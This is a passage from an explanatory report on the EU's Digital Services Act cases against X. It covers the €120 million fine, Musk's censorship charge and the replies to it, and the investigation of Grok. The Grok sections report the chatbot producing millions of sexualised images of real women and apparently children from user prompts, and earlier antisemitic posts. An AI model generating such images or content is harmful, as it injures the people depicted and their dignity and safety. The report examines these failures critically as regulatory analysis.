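On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene on X's side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) lists Musk's case and the joint case, which it numbers T-114/26. B.T. quotes Brett Shumate, an official in the department's civil division, as accusing the Commission of extending its authority to American companies that have no presence in its jurisdiction and do not operate there. This describes X poorly, since X has a subsidiary and more than 100 million users in the EU. It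 fits X.AI Holdings of Nevada better, but the department did not list that company's case.

The United States needs the court's permission to take part, according to AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). Cook and Chan report that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission had "a solid case" and was ready to defend it in court. The challenges were still pending at that point, and the fine stood.

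### What X has to change

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had 60 working days from 5 December 2025 to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark, and 90 working days to respond on the other two breaches, which concerned advertising records and researcher access. SCL explains that X had to submit an action plan for those two.

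The Commission accepted that plan on 16 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promises to improve the search tool, shorten the wait for reports, publish more information about each advertisement and provide a working API. It will also screen researchers' applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and stop prohibiting them from scraping public data. These promises address most of the faults the Commission found in its decision.

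The European Board for Digital Services, on which the national regulators sit, had reviewed the plan a month earlier. It found the proposed changes only partially adequate and the audit arrangements insufficient, so it judged the whole plan inadequate. The Commission approved the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. The board's concern about the audit seems justified, because X's previous auditors approved its advertising records even though they could not use the API.

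X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan. It must then submit an independent audit and follow any recommendations in it, or risk periodic penalty payments.

X displayed a banner about its verification policy between May and September 2025, but the Commission still found that December that the checkmark was in breach. The Commission's July 2026 announcement covered only advertising and researcher access. It gave no information about changes to the checkmark or whether X had paid the fine.

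## Is European regulation of X and Grok censorship, as Musk says?

The €120 million fine is poor evidence of censorship, because none of the three breaches concerned what users may post. Two other cases against X do concern content, but the Commission has not decided either. It opened one in December 2023, on illegal posts and manipulation, and the other in January 2026, on sexualised images made by Grok. For now, Musk's claim has to be judged by what the Commission is investigating and what the law lets it demand.

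### What Musk has said

Musk at first supported the DSA. In May 2022, while he was buying Twitter, he appeared in a video with Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, and called the law "exactly aligned with my thinking". The EU had not yet formally adopted it, so the video is better evidence of goodwill than of agreement with each duty.

Musk's tone changed once the Commission began to enforce the law. On 12 July 2024, the day the Commission issued its preliminary findings against X, he wrote that it had offered the company an "illegal secret deal" under which X would quietly censor speech and the Commission would not fine it. He said the other platforms had accepted.

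A month later, Breton published a letter to Musk hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, live on X. In it, Breton reminded Musk of X's duty to limit harmful content and mentioned the Commission's open cases. Musk replied with an obscene line from a film. ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026) describes the letter as pressure to "censor the interview".

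Breton did not ask X to cancel or cut the interview, and he mentioned freedom of expression in his letter. But he linked a lawful political event in the United States to cases in which the Commission could fine X, which is easy to read as a threat. The Commission said the next day that its president had not approved the letter's timing or wording, and Breton resigned that September. The letter is probably the best piece of evidence for Musk's charge, although the Commission took no action over the interview.

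The day after the December 2025 fine, Musk wrote that the EU should be abolished and sovereignty returned to its member countries. He also threatened a "response" against "the individuals who took this action against me" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*).

Later that month US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on what he called "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex". The restrictions applied to Breton and four people from groups that work on disinformation and online hate. None of the five held office at the Commission when it fined X. One was Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies harmful content online. Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, links the restriction on Ahmed to his research on hate speech on X. If that is right, the US government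 penalised a researcher for what he published, which is hard to defend as protecting free speech.

In January 2026, during the outcry over Grok's images, Musk said officials wanted an "excuse for censorship". Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* that he first defended users' right to generate anything legal. Musk also denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok, as Robins-Early (2026) reports in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*.

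### The "secret deal"

Under Article 71 of the DSA, a platform under investigation can offer to settle by making commitments that would bring it into line with the law. The Commission can make the commitments binding and close the case without a fine, but it must publish that decision. It can reopen the case if the platform breaks the commitments. Breton answered Musk that X's own staff had asked how the procedure worked.

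Such a settlement is legal and becomes public once the Commission accepts it. The talks beforehand are confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check either man's account. But the preliminary findings issued that day concerned checkmarks, advertising records and researcher access, and X could have fixed all three without removing any posts. Musk may have been referring to the separate investigation into content, but he offered no details or documents.

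His claim about other platforms is also doubtful. The Commission had not made any platform's commitments binding by July 2024. The first were TikTok's in August, which ended a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted further commitments from TikTok on its advertising records. Musk was right that a company can avoid a fine by agreeing to change its practices, but neither settlement required TikTok to censor speech.

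### The case for the charge

The censorship charge is stronger as a criticism of the Commission's powers than as a description of the fine. ADF International objects that the same institution interprets the rules, investigates companies and punishes them. X alleges "prosecutorial bias" in its case. A company can go to court, but only after a long investigation and a decision against it. ADF International also points out that the DSA allows a platform to be suspended, a far more serious threat than a fine.

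The duties are also vague. The systemic risks in Article 34 include harm to elections and public debate, which lawful posts can cause. Platforms risk heavy fines for removing too little, and users whose lawful posts are removed may not complain, so a cautious company has a reason to remove more than the law requires. The DSA also relies on national definitions of illegal content, some of which are broad. ADF International cites Germany, where insulting a politician can be a crime.

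The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argued in a July 2025 report that the DSA compels global platforms to restrict political speech that the US Constitution protects. The report drew on documents the committee had subpoenaed from technology companies. If a company applies one set of rules worldwide, pressure from EU regulators can also affect what Americans post.

The Commission made itself easier to criticize by taking so long to publish its decision against X that the committee released it first. Alexandre Alaphilippe, director of EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, had requested the text three weeks earlier. He told Jahangir and Hendrix that the Commission had to change its approach "before losing all its credibility". The Commission replied that it first had to check the decision for confidential information.

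### The replies

The Commission's main reply is that the DSA is "content-agnostic" and gives the Commission no authority over lawful speech. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters in September 2026 that the EU had a "sovereign right" to pass laws protecting its citizens, according to Cook and Chan. A group of American and European scholars argued to the House committee in 2025 that the DSA strengthens users' freedom of expression, because it gives them more control over moderation and ways to challenge it.

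Enforcement provides some evidence of this. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard for users to contest the removal of their posts. A regulator interested only in removing speech would have little reason to bring that case. Still, calling the DSA "content-agnostic" is too simple. It makes no speech illegal, but its duty to reduce harm to elections can affect how a platform treats lawful posts.

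Jackson and Szóka (2026), in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*, compare the committee's claims with the decision. The committee said the Commission had fined X for supplying advertising data in a spreadsheet. Jackson and Szóka point out that some files repeated an entry up to 57 times, which made them too large for other software to open. They also think X's checkmark would have been an easy deception case under American law.

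The committee also accused the Commission of demanding data about Americans. Jackson and Szóka reply that X had turned away American researchers who wanted to study risks in the EU. They concede that the page the committee cites is partly redacted, so the public text does not settle the point. But the data was already public, and X sells it.

Jackson and Szóka call a ban a last resort, and the legal conditions for one are stricter than either side usually mentions. The Commission must first exhaust its other powers, then ask the regulator in the platform's home country, which is Ireland for X, to go to court. A judge can temporarily restrict access if the breach continues, causes serious harm and amounts to a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. A case about misleading checkmarks is very unlikely to meet that test, though one about child abuse images might.

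The objection that the Commission both investigates and fines companies is reasonable, but it applies equally to EU competition law. It is not evidence that the Commission is suppressing opinions on X.

The claim that Brussels singles out X is weaker still. In November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over the "rabbit hole" effect of its recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced similar findings against Meta on 3 December over scam advertisements. These findings are not final, but neither company has X's reputation as a free-speech platform.

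### Illegal content and manipulation on X

The December 2023 investigation is a better test of Musk's censorship claim than the fine. According to IT-Online, it covers how X handles reports of illegal content, what X does about material such as terrorist posts, and the risks of its recommendation system. It also covers information manipulation, including whether Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write and rate, work well enough.

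The part on illegal content gives little support to the charge of censorship, because a platform can have a working system for handling reports and still reject those that are wrong. The part on manipulation is harder to judge, because a false statement about an election is often legal. Musk would have a much stronger case if the Commission asked X to remove or hide lawful opinions than if it asked for better detection of fake accounts, which few people would call censorship.

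In September 2025 the Commission also asked X about antisemitic posts that Grok had written that summer. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X's recommendation system, which X had said it would rebuild around Grok. Three years after opening the case, the Commission has not ruled on the parts about content.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X let users edit any image on the platform with Grok in one click. People used prompts such as "put her in a bikini" on photographs of women and children, and the results appeared publicly on X.

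The most widely cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 65% of the sample as photorealistic sexualised images, which implies about 3 million in total. The Center also found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, using an AI-assisted search and manual age checks. That implies about 23,000 in total, though the sample contained so few that the total could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

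The centre counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so not all of them were nude or illegal. The estimate alone therefore does not disprove Musk's denial, which was about naked children. The centre also did not have the prompts or original photographs, so it could not tell how many people had consented or whether the originals were already sexualised.

The centre is also in a long dispute with Musk, who has sued it. But The New York Times (2026) made its own conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women, at least 41% of Grok's posts, so the problem was very large by either estimate.

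X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks on undressing people on 14 January. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of Grok's images on X around the new year, but in less than 10% by 13–14 January. The timing suggests the paywall accounted for much of the drop. Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit images.

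Later tests were less encouraging. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. It also reports that SpaceX had put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its stock-market filing. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reports that in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to make child sexual abuse material.

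### The Grok investigation

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation, under way since 26 January, into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. Officials are also checking whether X sent them the risk assessment that the DSA requires before such a launch. X introduced restrictions in January, but an official told reporters at the time that they did not satisfy the Commission.

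Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok. If X never assessed Grok at all, the Commission could find a breach without deciding which images X should allow. She also found that X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", even though X called the area "highly adversarial".

The censorship charge is weakest here. Sexual images of real children are illegal throughout the EU and in the United States. American law is also stricter than the DSA in one respect. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States and Britain now give platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images made without consent, while the DSA sets no fixed deadline. Some of the bikini pictures of adults in the 3 million may well be lawful, and an order to block those would be more open to dispute. But the Commission says its concern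 is sexually explicit images and possible child abuse material.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not issued preliminary findings on Grok. X could still try to settle the case by offering commitments, the procedure that Musk called a secret deal.

France is running a separate criminal inquiry under its own law, not under the DSA or the AI Act. Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026, and Musk called the search a political attack. Vergnolle cites a March report in *Le Monde* that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value. This suspicion is not a court's finding.

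### The ban on "nudification" tools

The scandal also helped bring about the AI Act's ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that fines can reach €35 million and that the Commission is questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users through their platforms.

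xAI does not market Grok as a nudification tool, so its position depends on whether its safeguards are adequate. The findings from June and September would count against it if the same weaknesses remain. The ban does restrict what people can create, but it depends on consent and on the kind of image, whatever the user's opinions. Musk's own position in January was that users could generate anything within the law, and the law now excludes these images.

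Enforcement may be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban. This should matter less for Grok, which the AI Office supervises directly, than for small apps that rely on another company's model.

### The opposite criticism

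Many critics think the EU does too little. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and that the Commission must do more. His organisation, AlgorithmWatch, says X blocked its research into such images. The dispute over researchers' access matters in practice because outsiders cannot measure the harm without data.

Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. "Associated" is a broad category, and they confirmed that manipulated images were still online for only eight of the 50. They are more persuasive when they argue that the law relies on victims to find and report the images, and that its strictest duties cover the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites, often based abroad.

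Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the answer when the Commission has not yet enforced the existing rules against Grok. She asks what it can do about more contested harms if it cannot act effectively on child abuse images. The Commission was also slow to act on Meta's scam advertisements, taking more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. But Grok produced its millions of images in 11 days, and the Commission has been investigating them for more than ten months.
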